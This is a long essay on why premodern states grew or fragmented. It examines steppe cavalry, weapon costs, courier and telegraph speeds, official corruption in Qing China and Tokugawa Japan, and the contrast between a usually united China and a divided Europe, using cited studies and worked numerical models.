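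These results are good evidence that large states formed earlier and more often near the steppe, which is also one explanation for China's repeated unification. They are weaker evidence about why. In the simulation, horses only make the losers more likely to adopt the winners' institutions, and don't carry armies or messages any further. Anything else that spread outward from the steppe at the same rate would fit the maps equally well. Turchin and colleagues credit cavalry for the jump in the size of the largest states after 650 BC, while Taagepera mainly credits faster messages. Since messengers rode horses too, we can't use the timing to tell the two explanations apart.

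Bennett's later simulation (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, matched the historical record only when it included particular regional advances in military and agricultural efficiency. Causation may also run the other way. *Rise of the war machines* describes a common view that military technology improved because societies were becoming larger and more connected.

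### Bronze and iron

Bronze weapons were expensive because bronze is made from copper and tin, which often had to come from far away. Iron ore is common. According to one well-known argument, expensive bronze limited fighting to a small warrior class under centralized kingdoms, and cheap iron then broke up those kingdoms by arming everyone else. Quiggin, in *The Odyssey and the Bronze Age Collapse*, compares the result to a modern mass army. The Marxist historian Neil Faulkner adds that ironworking advanced fastest at the edges of the great powers and in the gaps between them, where their enemies lived.

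Book and Sword's *Why do We Think Iron Shatters Bronze?* (2018) points out that early iron swords were no better than bronze ones, so iron's advantage was its lower price. ACOUP's *The Late Bronze Age Collapse, A Very Brief Introduction* (2026) dates the collapse or severe decline of the major eastern Mediterranean states to between about 1220 and 1170 BC. By Faulkner's own account, iron became widespread only after 1200 BC, when the collapse had already begun. Iron is therefore unlikely to have started it, though it may have made the old kingdoms harder to rebuild.

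Cheap iron didn't keep states small for long either. Assyria equipped its standing army with iron, and by 660 BC it had grown larger than any earlier state. Cheap weapons let villagers arm themselves, but they also let a king with enough grain and tax revenue arm far more soldiers than any village can.

### Cannon and standing armies

The economist Richard Bean argued in *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973) that changes in warfare between about 1400 and 1600 raised the most efficient size for a European state. Before then, a local lord in a stone castle could hold out against a much larger army. Cannon could break the walls, but few lords could afford them. Moving the guns, powder and shot also took many more animals and men, all of whom had to eat. A contributor to a discussion on the blog Broadstreet suggests that in theory the cost of cannon centralized power, while handguns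 decentralized it.

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued more broadly that "war made the state and the state made war". Rulers who wanted to fight had to raise money, which required tax collectors and officials, who in turn made larger wars possible. Rulers who could not keep up lost their land to those who could. Cederman and colleagues describe this as a Darwinian logic that favours ever larger states, and note that it fails for the twentieth century, when the average state shrank despite two world wars.

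It may not describe early modern Europe very well either. The political scientist Scott Abramson compiled data on European states from 1100 to 1790 for *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), and found that many small states survived throughout. He attributed this to economic growth, which let rich towns pay for their own defence. In a 2023 reply, *War Did Make States*, Cederman and three co-authors matched maps of European borders with records of wars from 1490 to 1790, and found that war played a crucial part in the expansion of states.

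Both findings can be true. If one kingdom conquers a large neighbour while a hundred small principalities survive, war has created a bigger state but hardly changed the size of the typical one. Abramson's evidence counts against the claim that small states could not survive once there were cannon, and the reply supports the narrower claim that states that grew did so largely through war.

### Do costly weapons favour large states?

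The bronze and cannon arguments both rely on the rule that the more weapons cost, the more they favour large states over small ones. The rule works best for weapons with a large fixed cost. Suppose a set of siege guns costs 30. A state with a revenue of 100 can buy a set and spend the other 70 on soldiers, but five states with revenues of 20 each cannot buy one unless they pool their money. Bronze swords were also expensive, but a king could buy them one at a time. Their price limited how many people could fight, which strengthened the aristocracy, but a small kingdom could arm its aristocrats as well as a large one could.

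Fixed costs also affect whether one power controls a place or several fight over it. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* (Adamson and Kimbrough, 2018) extends Boulding's model by adding a fixed cost K that each side must pay to fight at a given place. Suppose the place is worth 100, and fighting there costs the more distant side three times as much per unit of effort. If both fight, the nearer side gets three quarters of the prize and makes a profit of 56 − K, while the distant side makes 6 − K. If K is 10, the distant side would lose by fighting, so it stays away and the nearer side controls the place alone. If K is close to zero, both fight. In laboratory experiments, higher fixed costs made exclusive territories more likely, as the model predicts, even when the players did not know how their effort affected their chances. Cheap weapons, including drones, may therefore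 produce disputed land instead of small, secure states.

Whether a weapon favours large states depends on its cost and on whether it is better for attack or defence. Castles were expensive but still helped small lords survive, while cannon helped the kings who besieged those castles. A state needed money rather than land to pay for either, so a rich city could afford guns that a larger but poorer principality could not.

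## How much did slow communication limit the reach of governments?

A ruler can't send an army to a province until he hears that it needs one. Before the telegraph, most messages travelled no faster than a runner, a horse or a ship, so news from the edge of a large state was often weeks or months old when it reached the capital. These delays limited how closely a government could direct events in its territory more than they limited how much territory it could hold.

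### Runners, riders and sails

King Darius of Persia built a road 2,700 km long from his capital, Susa, to Sardis near the Aegean Sea. Cornell College's *Ariadne* puts the ordinary journey at ninety days, or 30 km a day. Royal messages went much faster because each courier rode a single stage and passed the message to a fresh rider on a fresh horse. The reference site History of Information estimates that the messages covered the road in seven to nine days, or 300 to 390 km a day.

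The estimate is plausible. The Greek historian Herodotus wrote that the Persians posted one man and one horse for each of the ninety days the journey ordinarily took. If the couriers rode day and night, each could take about two hours to cover his 30 km and the message would still arrive in eight days. Tablets found at Persepolis also mention the relay, and Livius gives the road from Persepolis to Susa as 552 km in 23 stages, or 24 km each. *Connectivity and Communication in the Achaemenid Empire* cites the roads and the relay as evidence against the common assumption that Persia's size made internal communication difficult.

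Roman messages were usually slower. The emperor Augustus first used relays on the Persian model, but then switched to having one man carry a message the whole way, at about 50 miles (80 km) a day, so that the recipient could question him. Relay teams still carried the most urgent messages, covering 170 miles a day, according to the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Ancient Life Letter Perfect*. The historian Anne Kolb holds that the Roman service was a chain of stations about 12 km apart where official travellers could change horses, rather than a corps of messengers, according to a review of her book in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2002).

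Private letters took longer still. Before Augustus set up his service, Cicero thought 46 days remarkably quick for a letter from Rome to Cilicia, in what is now southern Turkey (quoted in Laudator Temporis Acti, 2020).

The Incas had no horses, so runners carried their messages along 40,000 km of footpaths (Headrick 2010, *A Double-Edged Sword*). In India around 1850, runners carried the mail at 4 or 5 km an hour, or about 110 km a day if they never stopped. China and the Mongols had courier networks too. The Mongols and Persians both relied on horses to carry messages, but the Mongols held more than four times as much land as Persia at its peak, so the speed of a horse can't have set a fixed limit on the size of a state.

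Sailing ships could be slower than any of these. Until the 1830s, a letter between Britain and India took four to six months each way, and ships then waited months in port for the right winds. A reply therefore took a year, and sometimes two.

### Hearing of a revolt

Suppose Sardis revolts and the king has to send an army from Susa, which marches at 30 km a day. If an ordinary traveller brings the news, it takes 90 days to arrive and the army takes another 90, so the rebels have 180 days to prepare. If the Persian relay brings it in 8 days, they have 98. With instant news they would still have 90. The relay therefore saved 82 of the 90 days that faster news could save. To save more than the remaining 8, the king needed a faster army or troops already nearby.

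The British had troops nearby when Indian soldiers rebelled in May 1857. The news took forty days to reach London, but telegraph lines already linked India's main cities. The correspondent of The Times wrote that without the telegraph, the British commander would "lose the effect of half his force". That is one observer's impression, but the reasoning is sound, because a commander who knows where the enemy is can move the same soldiers to where he needs them. Hill writes in an unpublished draft, *The Agency Problem of Empire*, that the British had effectively put down the rebellion before London heard of it, but this contradicts Hill's own dates, which have the rebellion lasting thirteen months.

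### Giving orders

An official who asked for instructions had to wait for his question to reach the capital and the answer to come back. At the speed of Cicero's letter, a governor in Cilicia would have waited three months. A governor in India would have waited at least a year, and by then the problem had usually passed or changed. Governors therefore had to decide for themselves, and the government could only approve or punish their decisions afterwards.

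A state could be very large despite slow communication, as long as it was not very centralized. The East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain, conquered and held an enormous territory this way. According to Headrick, it occupied a few strategic cities and taxed the countryside, but left Indian society largely as it was.

Distance caused only part of the delay. In 1852 the governor-general of India, the Marquess of Dalhousie, complained that government business there moved slowly even when everyone agreed on a measure. He blamed both the distance from England and the number of officials, boards and governments that had to write to one another about each measure.

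### Gathering representatives

A letter can pass from rider to rider, but a representative has to make the whole journey himself. At 30 km a day, someone who lives 400 km from the assembly spends almost four weeks travelling there and back, compared with about a week for someone who lives 100 km away.

In *When Distance Mattered* (2010), the political scientist David Stasavage argued that slow communication kept large European states from having strong national assemblies. Towns were willing to raise money for a king if they could monitor how he spent it, which required their assembly to meet often. An assembly could refuse taxes without frequent meetings, since it only had to meet when the king asked for one. Stasavage therefore expected assemblies in large states to meet less often and have less control over spending than those in small states, but to be just as likely to have a veto on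 taxes.

He tested this on 24 European states between 1250 and 1800. For each state, he recorded whether it had an assembly, how often the assembly met, and whether it could veto taxes and audit spending. His measures of size included the average straight-line distance a representative would have to travel. He controlled for population and the threat of war, and repeated the analysis without city-states in case they were atypical.

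*State Formation, Regime Change, and Economic Development* (Møller 2017) reports results that fit the argument. Assemblies met more than once every two years on average in the smallest quarter of states, but less than once every three years in the largest quarter. Larger states were also less likely to have an assembly at all or to let it oversee spending. Size was unrelated to whether assemblies could veto taxes. This helps to rule out the idea that large states simply had stronger kings, because a strong king would have wanted to abolish the veto as well.

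Stasavage then used his results to predict how often France's regional assemblies met. The predictions were reasonably good for eleven of thirteen regions, but Normandy and Brittany had more meetings than he predicted from their size.

The evidence has weaknesses. In an interview with Novak and Slauter (2012), *Small States, Big Credit*, Stasavage said the effect of size is hard to establish because these states changed little in size over time. He also called some of the data on assemblies "educated guesswork". Even with a weak national assembly, a king might still have to negotiate with his subjects. The University of Oxford's *Power over the most Powerful* points out that at least 25 local assemblies met regularly in France and handled taxation until the Revolution. Distance made it hard to negotiate with the whole country in one place, so the king negotiated region by region.

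Slow travel may have helped small states survive by giving them an advantage in borrowing. City-states could issue long-term debt from the thirteenth century, while territorial states could do so only from the sixteenth. Stasavage attributes much of this advantage to assemblies in which lenders could monitor the city's finances, though he found that borrowing became harder when merchants lost control of those assemblies. A small city that couldn't raise as many men as a large kingdom could borrow money to hire soldiers.

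### Clay, papyrus and paper

The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis argued in *Empire and Communications* (1950) that the material people write on affects how they govern. Papyrus and paper are light, so a government can send orders and records over long distances, which favours large, centralized states. Stone, clay and parchment last longer, and Innis thought they favoured decentralization and the authority of priests. On this account, papyrus helped Rome govern its empire, clay suited the city-states of Sumer in southern Iraq, and parchment suited the monastic Europe that followed Rome. Innis added that an empire needed both kinds of material to last.

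The practical part of Innis's claim is easy to accept, since a courier can carry many more orders on papyrus than on clay. His broader historical claim is hard to test. He groups parchment with stone and clay even though it is easy to carry, which makes the theory fit medieval Europe better than classifying materials by weight alone would. And if lasting empires need both kinds of material, almost any large empire that used several materials fits the theory. Persia kept records on clay tablets, for example, but Innis could point to its use of alphabetic writing on lighter materials. Counting surviving documents wouldn't settle the question, because clay survives much better than papyrus.

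Paper came into use in China around AD 100 and spread west over roughly the next thousand years. Yet the share of humanity under the largest governments has shown no lasting rise since about AD 100. This suggests that paper did not greatly extend the reach of governments, but the evidence is weak because so much else changed over the same centuries.

### The telegraph

The electric telegraph provides a much better test, because within a few years it made messages far faster while people and goods still had to travel by ship or train. *The Development of Telegraphy, 1870–1900* (Wenzlhuemer, 2007) describes this as the separation of communication from transport. Fire beacons had been faster than horses for thousands of years, but they could send only signals agreed in advance. The semaphore, which passed visual signals from tower to tower, could send a wider range of messages, but it was useless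 at night and in cloudy weather. The original French network needed 556 stations to cover 4,800 km.

The table shows Headrick's figures for messages between Britain and India.

| Method | Date | Time one way |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing ship around Africa | Until the 1830s | 4 to 6 months |
| First steamer to Suez, then overland and by sea | 1830 | 59 days |
| Regular steamship service | 1858 | 4 to 6 weeks |
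| Telegraph through the Ottoman Empire | 1865 | 6 days 9 hours |
| Undersea cable | 1870 | 6 hours |
| Undersea cable | 1900 | 1 to 2 hours |

Between the 1830s and 1870, the delay fell from about five months to six hours, a factor of 600. The 1865 line was less useful than its speed suggests. Bad weather and bandits often interrupted it, and few of the operators along the way knew English, so they garbled many messages. It was also expensive, at £2 17s for twenty words. At that rate, a 1,000-word letter would have cost more than £140.

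Historians have usually held that the telegraph took away colonial governors' autonomy. A governor who had once acted first and explained himself later could now get orders from London before he acted. The British and French governments provided an early example in the Crimean War, when they used telegraph lines to interfere in military operations in 1854–55.

Fletcher (2012), in *Communicating Empire*, tested this claim for Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in the second half of the nineteenth century. Fletcher compared telegrams with the letters and memos officials wrote at the same time, both between London and the colony and between the governor and his regional officials. Fletcher found that telegrams did not transform the government's practices, although the usual claim implies they should have changed how officials made decisions. Officials added the telegraph to their existing system of letters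 and used it for limited purposes. They telegraphed during a cholera outbreak in 1877, a riot in 1883 and the collapse of a major bank, when a letter would have arrived too late to help.

Ceylon is only one colony, and officials in London may have watched others more closely. But the telegraph probably had a limited effect elsewhere too, because officials still needed time to agree on an answer. Suppose letters take ten months there and back, and officials take two months to decide. A telegraph cuts the wait from twelve months to about two, and after that a faster telegraph makes almost no difference. Officials could receive questions from every colony within hours, but they had no more time to consider them than before.

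### Did London pay governors to behave?

Hill looked for the telegraph's effect in governors' salaries. An employer who cannot watch a worker may pay him more than he could earn elsewhere, so that he has something to lose if he misbehaves. Ignoring interest, a dismissed governor loses

F = B(n − x)

where B is the yearly bonus over his next-best job, n is the number of years he could have expected to serve and x is the number of years he keeps his post before London removes him. Suppose a loss of £2,000 is enough to keep a governor honest, and he expects to serve five years. If it takes a year to remove him, the bonus has to be £500. If London can remove him at once, £400 is enough. So if London used salaries in this way, they should have fallen when the telegraph arrived.

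Hill collected 2,581 salary records for governors and other colonial administrators from 1864 onwards and compared salaries within each colony before and after a cable connected it to London. The cable companies generally connected colonies in order along the route, so the timing had little to do with how well a governor behaved. After the connection, salaries were £34 lower on average, with a standard error of £30, so the true change could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of £93 and a rise of £25. Average salaries ranged from about £1,900 in the Caribbean to £6,000 in Asia, so even a fall of £93 would have been small.

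Hill concludes that London did not use high salaries to discipline its governors. The result is weaker evidence about whether governors lost their autonomy. If salaries had never served to keep governors honest, there was no reason for them to fall when the telegraph arrived, even if it greatly tightened London's control.

Faster messages also do not make reports more truthful. In 1878 Sir Bartle Frere, the governor of the Cape Colony in southern Africa, wanted a war with the neighbouring Zulu kingdom. According to Hill, he and another official, Theophilus Shepstone, falsely told the British government that the Zulu king had a large standing army and was about to attack. The war that followed cost Britain £4.9 million and killed thousands of Zulus. A telegraph cable would only have delivered the same false reports sooner. The government could have sent inspectors, but it would have had to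 check their reports too.

Hill argues that London relied instead on people in the colonies who could watch the governor directly. In colonies with many British settlers, London gave the settlers control over domestic policy. Eleven of the eighteen colonies on Hill's list received this power before 1866, when the first lasting telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic.

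## Why did distant rulers lose control of their own officials?

Rulers lost control of distant officials because they could seldom check what those officials did. Most officials could therefore steal with a fairly small risk of losing their posts.

### When does an official stay honest?

Let V be what a post is worth to the official who holds it, counting the pay and rank he expects in the coming years. Let G be what he can gain by stealing, and p the probability that the ruler catches and dismisses him. He stays honest as long as

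pV ≥ G

If p equals p₀ in the capital and falls by c for each day of travel from it, the ruler controls officials who are up to d days away, where

d = (p₀ − G/V)/c

In an invented example, an official can steal 200 but loses a post worth 1,000 if caught, so he stays honest if the chance of detection is at least 0.2. That chance is 0.5 in the capital and falls by 0.01 per day of travel, so the ruler loses control of officials more than 30 days away. If better supervision halves the decline to 0.005 per day, the limit becomes 60 days. On open land, where travel is equally easy in every direction, doubling the radius quadruples the area the ruler can govern.

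Higher pay helps less, since doubling the value of the post to 2,000 extends control only from 30 days to 40. At 45 days the chance of detection is 0.05, so the post would have to be worth 4,000 to prevent a theft of 200, and beyond 50 days no salary is high enough. At some distance it becomes cheaper to let officials steal than to pay them enough not to. The ruler can still hold provinces beyond that distance, but he collects less from them.

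A ruler's control also reaches less far when officials have more to steal. If the gain from theft rises from 200 to 400, control ends at 10 days instead of 30. A province can therefore become harder to govern as it grows richer.

### Light taxes and heavy burdens in Qing China

The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911, had absolute power in theory but collected very little tax. In *Size and Dynastic Decline* (2011), the economist Tuan-Hwee Sng attributes this to the size of the country. In Sng's model, the emperor sets a tax rate and officials add an illegal surcharge for themselves. Peasants rebel if the total exceeds what they will tolerate. No single official can prevent a rebellion by taking less, so officials ignore the risk, and the emperor has to keep his own tax low enough that the surcharges don't push the total past that limit.

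Sng and Moriguchi (2014), in *Asia's little divergence*, use a version that is easy to work through. A province produces Y, the ruler audits it with probability A, and an official whom the audit exposes pays a fine X. If the official takes a share θ of output, an audit exposes him with probability θ² (the simplest form they suggest). He gains θY and expects to lose Aθ²X, so his best choice is

θ = Y/(2AX)

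The table uses invented numbers. Peasants will bear a total burden of 40 percent, and the fine is 1,000. The ruler of a small state can audit half his provinces, and the ruler of a large one only a quarter.

| State | Province's output | Official takes | Ruler can tax | Ruler's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| Small | 200 | 20% | 20% | 40 |
| Large | 100 | 20% | 20% | 20 |
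| Large | 200 | 40% | 0% | 0 |

The peasants pay 40 percent in every row. When output doubles, the ruler of the small state gains revenue, but the ruler of the large state loses all revenue because theft grows faster than the tax base.

Sng tested the prediction about distance with records of Chinese prefectures (groups of counties) from around 1820. Land tax per head fell with distance from Beijing along the imperial courier routes, and so did the number of counties in a given area, even after Sng allowed for population density. Both patterns held when Sng left out prefectures more than 2,000 km away. Distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, two earlier capitals, had no clear effect, so the Qing had probably not just inherited an old administrative map.

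The location of the capital also seems to have affected where people lived. Lu, Ou and Zhong (2021), in *Political Governance and Urban System*, studied 240 counties before and after the Ming dynasty moved the capital from Nanjing to Beijing in 1421. Before the move, counties further from Beijing tended to have more people, but afterwards they had fewer.

These results show that government was thinner far from Beijing, but not that poor monitoring was the reason. An emperor might also tax remote provinces lightly because carrying the revenue home is expensive. An older episode supports Sng's emphasis on size. In the sixth century, three rival states governed China through about 2,300 counties. Less than fifty years later, the Sui dynasty had reunited the country and governed it through 1,255.

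China's record also fits the prediction about growth. Its population roughly tripled between 1650 and 1850, but the number of counties stayed at about 1,500. Sng calculates that tax revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6 percent of the population in 1685, 5.4 percent in 1753 and 2.3 percent in 1848. The decline began well before the rebellions and foreign wars of the nineteenth century.

Meanwhile, according to one estimate that Sng cites, a county magistrate in the early nineteenth century made about 30,000 taels of silver a year illegally, on top of an official income of at most about 2,300. For 1,500 magistrates, that is 45 million taels a year, more than the roughly 40 million in tax silver that reached the treasury. Sng concedes that such estimates are open to question, but even if the true figure were half as large, magistrates would have kept more than half as much as the state received.

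Chinese emperors struggled to tell theft from normal practice, because magistrates had to add some surcharge to taxes to cover the cost of collection, and that cost varied from place to place. The Kangxi emperor said privately that he would call a magistrate honest if he added no more than 10 percent. Slow messages were only a small part of the problem. An urgent report took 10 days to travel between Beijing and Shanghai, which is quick for a country of that size.

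But size can't be the whole explanation, because earlier dynasties taxed more even though they also governed very large territories and their messengers were no faster. Marginal Revolution's *Was there ever a Chinese tea party?* (2011) quotes the historian Victor Lieberman's estimates that imperial revenue was about 13 percent of national income under the Northern Song in 1080 and 6 to 8 percent under the Ming in 1550. *Fiscal Policy and Institutions in Imperial China* adds that major dynasties before the Qing usually raised taxes through large reforms around mid-dynasty. The Qing left total taxes almost unchanged while the population and the economy nearly tripled.

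Many historians credit the low taxes to the Confucian ideal of benevolent rule. Sng replies that the emperors had practical reasons to be benevolent, since even a modest tax increase could fall heavily on the poor once officials added their share. His argument explains the lower taxes in distant provinces better than it explains why the Qing collected so much less than the Song.

### A smaller state with the same methods

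Sng and Moriguchi compared China with Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who held power from 1600 to 1868. The shogun governed about 15 percent of Japan's farmland himself and left the rest to some 260 lords, who ran their own domains. China's main provinces covered almost 90 times as much land as the shogun's domain. Both governments professed Confucian ideals, relied on magistrates whom they moved from post to post, and sent out inspectors. Japan taxed more than China, and war can't explain the difference because Japan was at peace for most of the period.

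Just before the Opium War of 1839–42, the Chinese state collected at most 2 percent of national income, while the shogun collected more than 15 percent of the income of his domain. Some smaller domains taxed even more heavily. The official rate averaged 34 percent of the harvest in the shogun's domain, 40 percent in Choshu in 1840, and 50 to 55 percent in Aizu between 1637 and 1764. (Official rates overstate what peasants actually paid.)

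Japanese officials seem to have stolen less than Chinese officials. A magistrate in the 1790s estimated that villagers in a typical Japanese district spent about 1 percent of their output on bribing and entertaining officials. In one of the worst cases the shogun's government prosecuted, bribes came to 12.8 percent. The estimate for China as a whole in 1850 is more than 20 percent.

The shogun had only 40 to 50 magistrates, who reported directly to his cabinet. But Japan differed from China in more than size. Each Japanese village owed its taxes collectively and divided them among its residents, so officials rarely dealt with individual peasants. China had tried a similar system under the Ming, but it broke down as people moved to the frontier and left their neighbours to cover their share. The prediction about growth is also hard to test in Japan, because the population barely grew after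 the early 1700s.

The Qing emperor still collected far more in total than the shogun did. A ruler who cares about total revenue may prefer a much larger country, even if the state collects a smaller share of its income. Weak control over officials, like slow messages, therefore limited what a state could do in its provinces more than how many provinces it could have.

### Would better monitoring have raised taxes?

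In Sng's account, the emperor wanted to watch his officials more closely but couldn't afford to. Ma and Rubin (2018) argue in *The Paradox of Power* that a ruler might deliberately choose a weak administration. An absolute ruler can promise his officials a good salary, but nobody can stop him from confiscating their wealth in the next crisis. Officials know this, so they place less value on any income the ruler can see.

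As an invented example, suppose the emperor has a 50% chance of seizing any wealth he can find. A salary of 600 is then worth only 300 to an official, the same as a hidden income of 300. The emperor can therefore attract the official more cheaply by paying a tiny salary and letting him collect extra in secret, but only if the emperor can't find the money. If he builds an administration that can find it, the hidden income also loses half its value. Ma and Rubin call the low-salary arrangement a "low wage-low tax" equilibrium, in which the emperor asks for little tax and tolerates illegal fees.

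The two theories disagree about what better monitoring would have done. In Sng's model, officials would have stolen less and the emperor could have raised taxes. In Ma and Rubin's, officials would also have had more to fear from the emperor, so taxes would have risen only if something also restrained him. Ma and Rubin point to Europe, where governments with some constitutional limits could pay officials well and collect much more tax per head.

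A Chinese reform of 1785 provides some evidence. Until then, county magistrates had collected a local surtax and spent it themselves, with almost no supervision. The reform made them send the money to the provincial treasury, which was supposed to send it back. *Top-down Monitoring or Top-down Encroachment* (Hao and Liu, 2023) compares counties where the surtax was large, so the reform mattered more, with counties where it was small.

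The reform backfired. Doubling a county's surtax raised the probability that it would fail to meet its central tax target by 9.4 percentage points, when the average probability was about 3.6 percent. The affected counties reported more natural disasters, which entitled them to tax relief, although weather records show no increase. They also charged more illegal fees, had more tax protests, and suffered more famines when disasters did strike. Hao and Liu argue that the provinces kept some of the money, so magistrates made up the loss by taking from the central government and the peasants.

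This supports Ma and Rubin's view that officials have reason to fear a superior who can see their income. But provincial governments took the money, and the reform gave them control of it as well as information about it, so we can't tell what would have happened if inspectors had been able to see the accounts but not take the money. Taking control from the counties didn't always do harm. In an earlier study, *Taxation, fiscal capacity, and credible commitment in eighteenth‐century China*, Hao and Liu (2020) found that another reform, which put informal county surtaxes under provincial governors, made famine relief after exceptional disasters more frequent.

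### What rulers tried

A governor who stays in one place for decades can build a following and become hard to remove. China therefore rotated its county magistrates, usually every three years, and barred them from serving in their home county. But a new magistrate had to rely on local clerks, who knew the tax rolls and often shared their illegal takings with him. He also had little reason to care what happened to the county after he left.

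The Qing emperor had 56 censors in the provinces to report on misconduct, or one for about every 27 counties. More censors would have caught more corrupt officials, but the emperor would have had to watch the censors too. Subjects could report on officials without pay, and two emperors invited them to send petitions. Both changed their minds when they received far more complaints than they could investigate. In Japan, the shogun's government was small enough to investigate every petition, and it punished people who made false claims.

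Rulers could also punish corruption more severely, but investigators make mistakes. If honest officials risk severe penalties for crimes they did not commit, they may refuse to serve, leaving the ruler with the dishonest ones. This may be one reason the Qing prosecuted very few of the 400 or so officials it impeached for corruption between 1736 and 1795.

The shogun made each lord live in Edo, now Tokyo, every other year, and leave his wife and heir there as hostages when he went home. This gave the lords much more to lose by rebelling. It also forced them to pay for two households, but it brought the shogun no tax because he had no right to tax their land.

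Under **tax farming**, a ruler sells the right to collect a tax for a fixed sum, and the buyer keeps anything he collects above that sum. The ruler no longer needs to know how much the buyer collects, but he gives up any growth in revenue, and the buyer profits by taking more from taxpayers. The Qing used licensed agents in this way for salt and commercial taxes.

After 1850 the Qing applied much the same principle to whole provinces. The Taiping Rebellion forced the court to hand power to provincial governors, who sent Beijing a fixed amount of silver each year and kept the rest. According to Sng, the governors suppressed the rebellion and then eased the burden on peasants without reducing the state's income. But the court never fully recovered the powers it had given up.

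Some rulers governed indirectly, through local princes. A prince who expects to leave his land to his son has more reason to look after it than a magistrate who will be gone in three years. He also knows the place and doesn't need a salary. But the ruler has to accept a modest tribute, and the prince keeps his own followers, who may support him if he decides to break away.

### What the capital has to know

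To catch an official stealing taxes, a ruler has to know how much was owed. If his records show 10,000 plots of land that each owe two coins, a magistrate who sends only 15,000 coins has to explain what happened to the other 5,000. Without such records, the magistrate can say the county is poor. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for how easily a central government can see who lives where, who owns what and how much the land produces. His examples of ways to increase legibility include land registers, permanent surnames and standard weights and measures.

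The Qing court in Beijing knew how much tax each county owed but could not keep track of each household's share. Depending on the region, peasants paid in silver, copper coins, rice, wheat, millet or beans, and magistrates set the exchange rates. In the 1840s some commoners paid up to 16,000 copper coins for each measure of rice they owed, when the market price was below 3,000. In Japan, officials assessed fields, forests, mines and even fishing grounds in a single unit, a quantity of rice, which made it easier to compare one village's payments with another's.

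Rulers needed officials to collect this information, which brought back the original problem. When the Qing tried small land surveys, the surveyors used them to extort fees. When the Yongzheng emperor encouraged officials to compete in reporting newly cleared farmland, they reported fields that did not exist, and peasants had to pay tax on them. The dynasty never carried out a national land survey.

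Legibility has another drawback, which Scott emphasized. A register simple enough to use in the capital leaves out most of what local people know, such as which fields flood or who shares a well. A government that has only the register to go on may give orders that make no sense locally.

### Do larger populations disperse power?

If large states are hard to run from the centre, they should leave more decisions to others. In *A general theory of power concentration*, Gerring, Maguire and Jaeger (2018) find that states with more people have less concentrated authority, using data on most sovereign states going back to the nineteenth century. They attribute this to disagreement and distrust, which they expect to grow with population, rather than to the difficulty of watching officials. *Population and Politics* reports that the link holds for most of the measures it uses, including federalism,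 the share of revenue raised locally, and checks and balances.

The link is weaker in earlier periods. The Independent Media Institute's *Scale Raises the Ceiling but Fiscal Foundations Determine Whether Autocracy or Democracy* (2026) describes a study of 31 premodern societies in which population was only weakly related to how concentrated power was. How rulers raised money mattered more. Power was more widely shared where rulers relied on broad internal taxes than where they could live off mines, long-distance trade, forced labour or war. This may be because people who pay taxes can bargain over them.

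Formal institutions can also be misleading. The Qing emperor personally approved every death sentence and the appointment of every magistrate, so by most measures his government was highly centralized. Yet the magistrate decided what a peasant actually paid in taxes. Even when a state concentrates authority in the capital, officials elsewhere can make many of its decisions without the ruler's consent, and sometimes without his knowledge.

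*Historical Government* (Heldring 2025) reviews the evidence and finds no path by which states solved these problems one by one and advanced from personal rule to professional bureaucracy. Heldring used Seshat, a database of past societies, to track how political communities moved between levels of complexity, which older theories arranged in a sequence from small bands to states. At every level, a community was at least as likely to become simpler or disappear as to stay the same or become more complex. The data also show no correlation between a community's complexity and its size, which fits the many large empires that governed through local princes and a small staff. Heldring calls these analyses tentative, and they depend on how researchers classify societies that left few records.

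## Why was China usually united and Europe divided?

China proper, the farmland south of the Great Wall, covers about 2.8 million km², and Western Europe covers about 2.5 million. Until the nineteenth century, both relied on horses and sailing ships to carry messages and supplies. Around AD 100, the Han Empire dominated China and the Roman Empire dominated Europe. After those empires fell, China reunified several times, but Europe never did. Comparing them therefore helps separate the effect of distance from other influences on the size of states.

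China was united for a little over half of its imperial history, though the share depends on what counts as unity. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) counts 1,008 years of rule by a single government between AD 0 and 1800, or 56 percent. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,142 of the 2,132 years from 221 BC to 1911, or 54 percent. The historian Walter Scheidel uses a looser test, whether one state dominated the others. East Asia met this test in 68 percent of years between 220 BC and 1875, while Europe had a balance between several powers in 98 percent of years from 1500 to 2000, according to figures from his book *Escape from Rome* quoted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same name (2019). Europe had 37 states in AD 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300.

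### Threats from one side or several

Ko and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of outside attacks. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, where farmland met the Eurasian steppe. The nomads who lived on this grassland could raid on horseback and retreat, and they had no towns for a Chinese army to capture. Western Europe was further from the steppe, but it faced Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east.

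In their model, a region is a line of length 1. A threat arrives at one end or both and weakens as it moves inland. Each state has one main army, which is strongest at the capital. Rulers have to protect a certain share of the population or face a revolution.

Suppose that share is 80 percent and the whole line yields 30 in tax. A threat loses 10 in strength for each tenth of the line it crosses. An army of strength M costs M²/100 and loses strength equal to 200 times the square of its distance from the capital. The table shows the results for these invented numbers.

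| Threat | One state | Two equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 60 from one end | Army of 40 costs 16, tax is 30 | Exposed state's army of 40 costs 16, its tax is 15 |
| 40 from both ends | Army of 62 costs 38, tax is 30 | Each army of 30 costs 9, each state's tax is 15 |

Against the one-sided threat, a single state puts its capital a fifth of the way along the line, where the threat has weakened to 40, and can easily afford the army it needs. If two states share the line, the exposed one needs the same army but collects only half the tax, so it fails. Against the two-sided threat, a single state has to defend both ends from the middle. Its army loses 32 on the way to either end, and the state can't afford one strong enough to make up for that. Two states with capitals near the ends can afford the armies they need, although competing with each other for territory would add to their costs.

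A single state could avoid this problem with a second strong army, but its general might rebel. The Tang emperor Xuanzong gave his frontier governors more power to speed up defence, and in 755 the strongest of them, An Lushan, revolted. Commanders of Rome's largest field armies started civil wars in AD 69 and 193. The model therefore depends on how far rulers can trust their generals, as well as on how quickly armies weaken with distance.

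### Capitals, taxes and population

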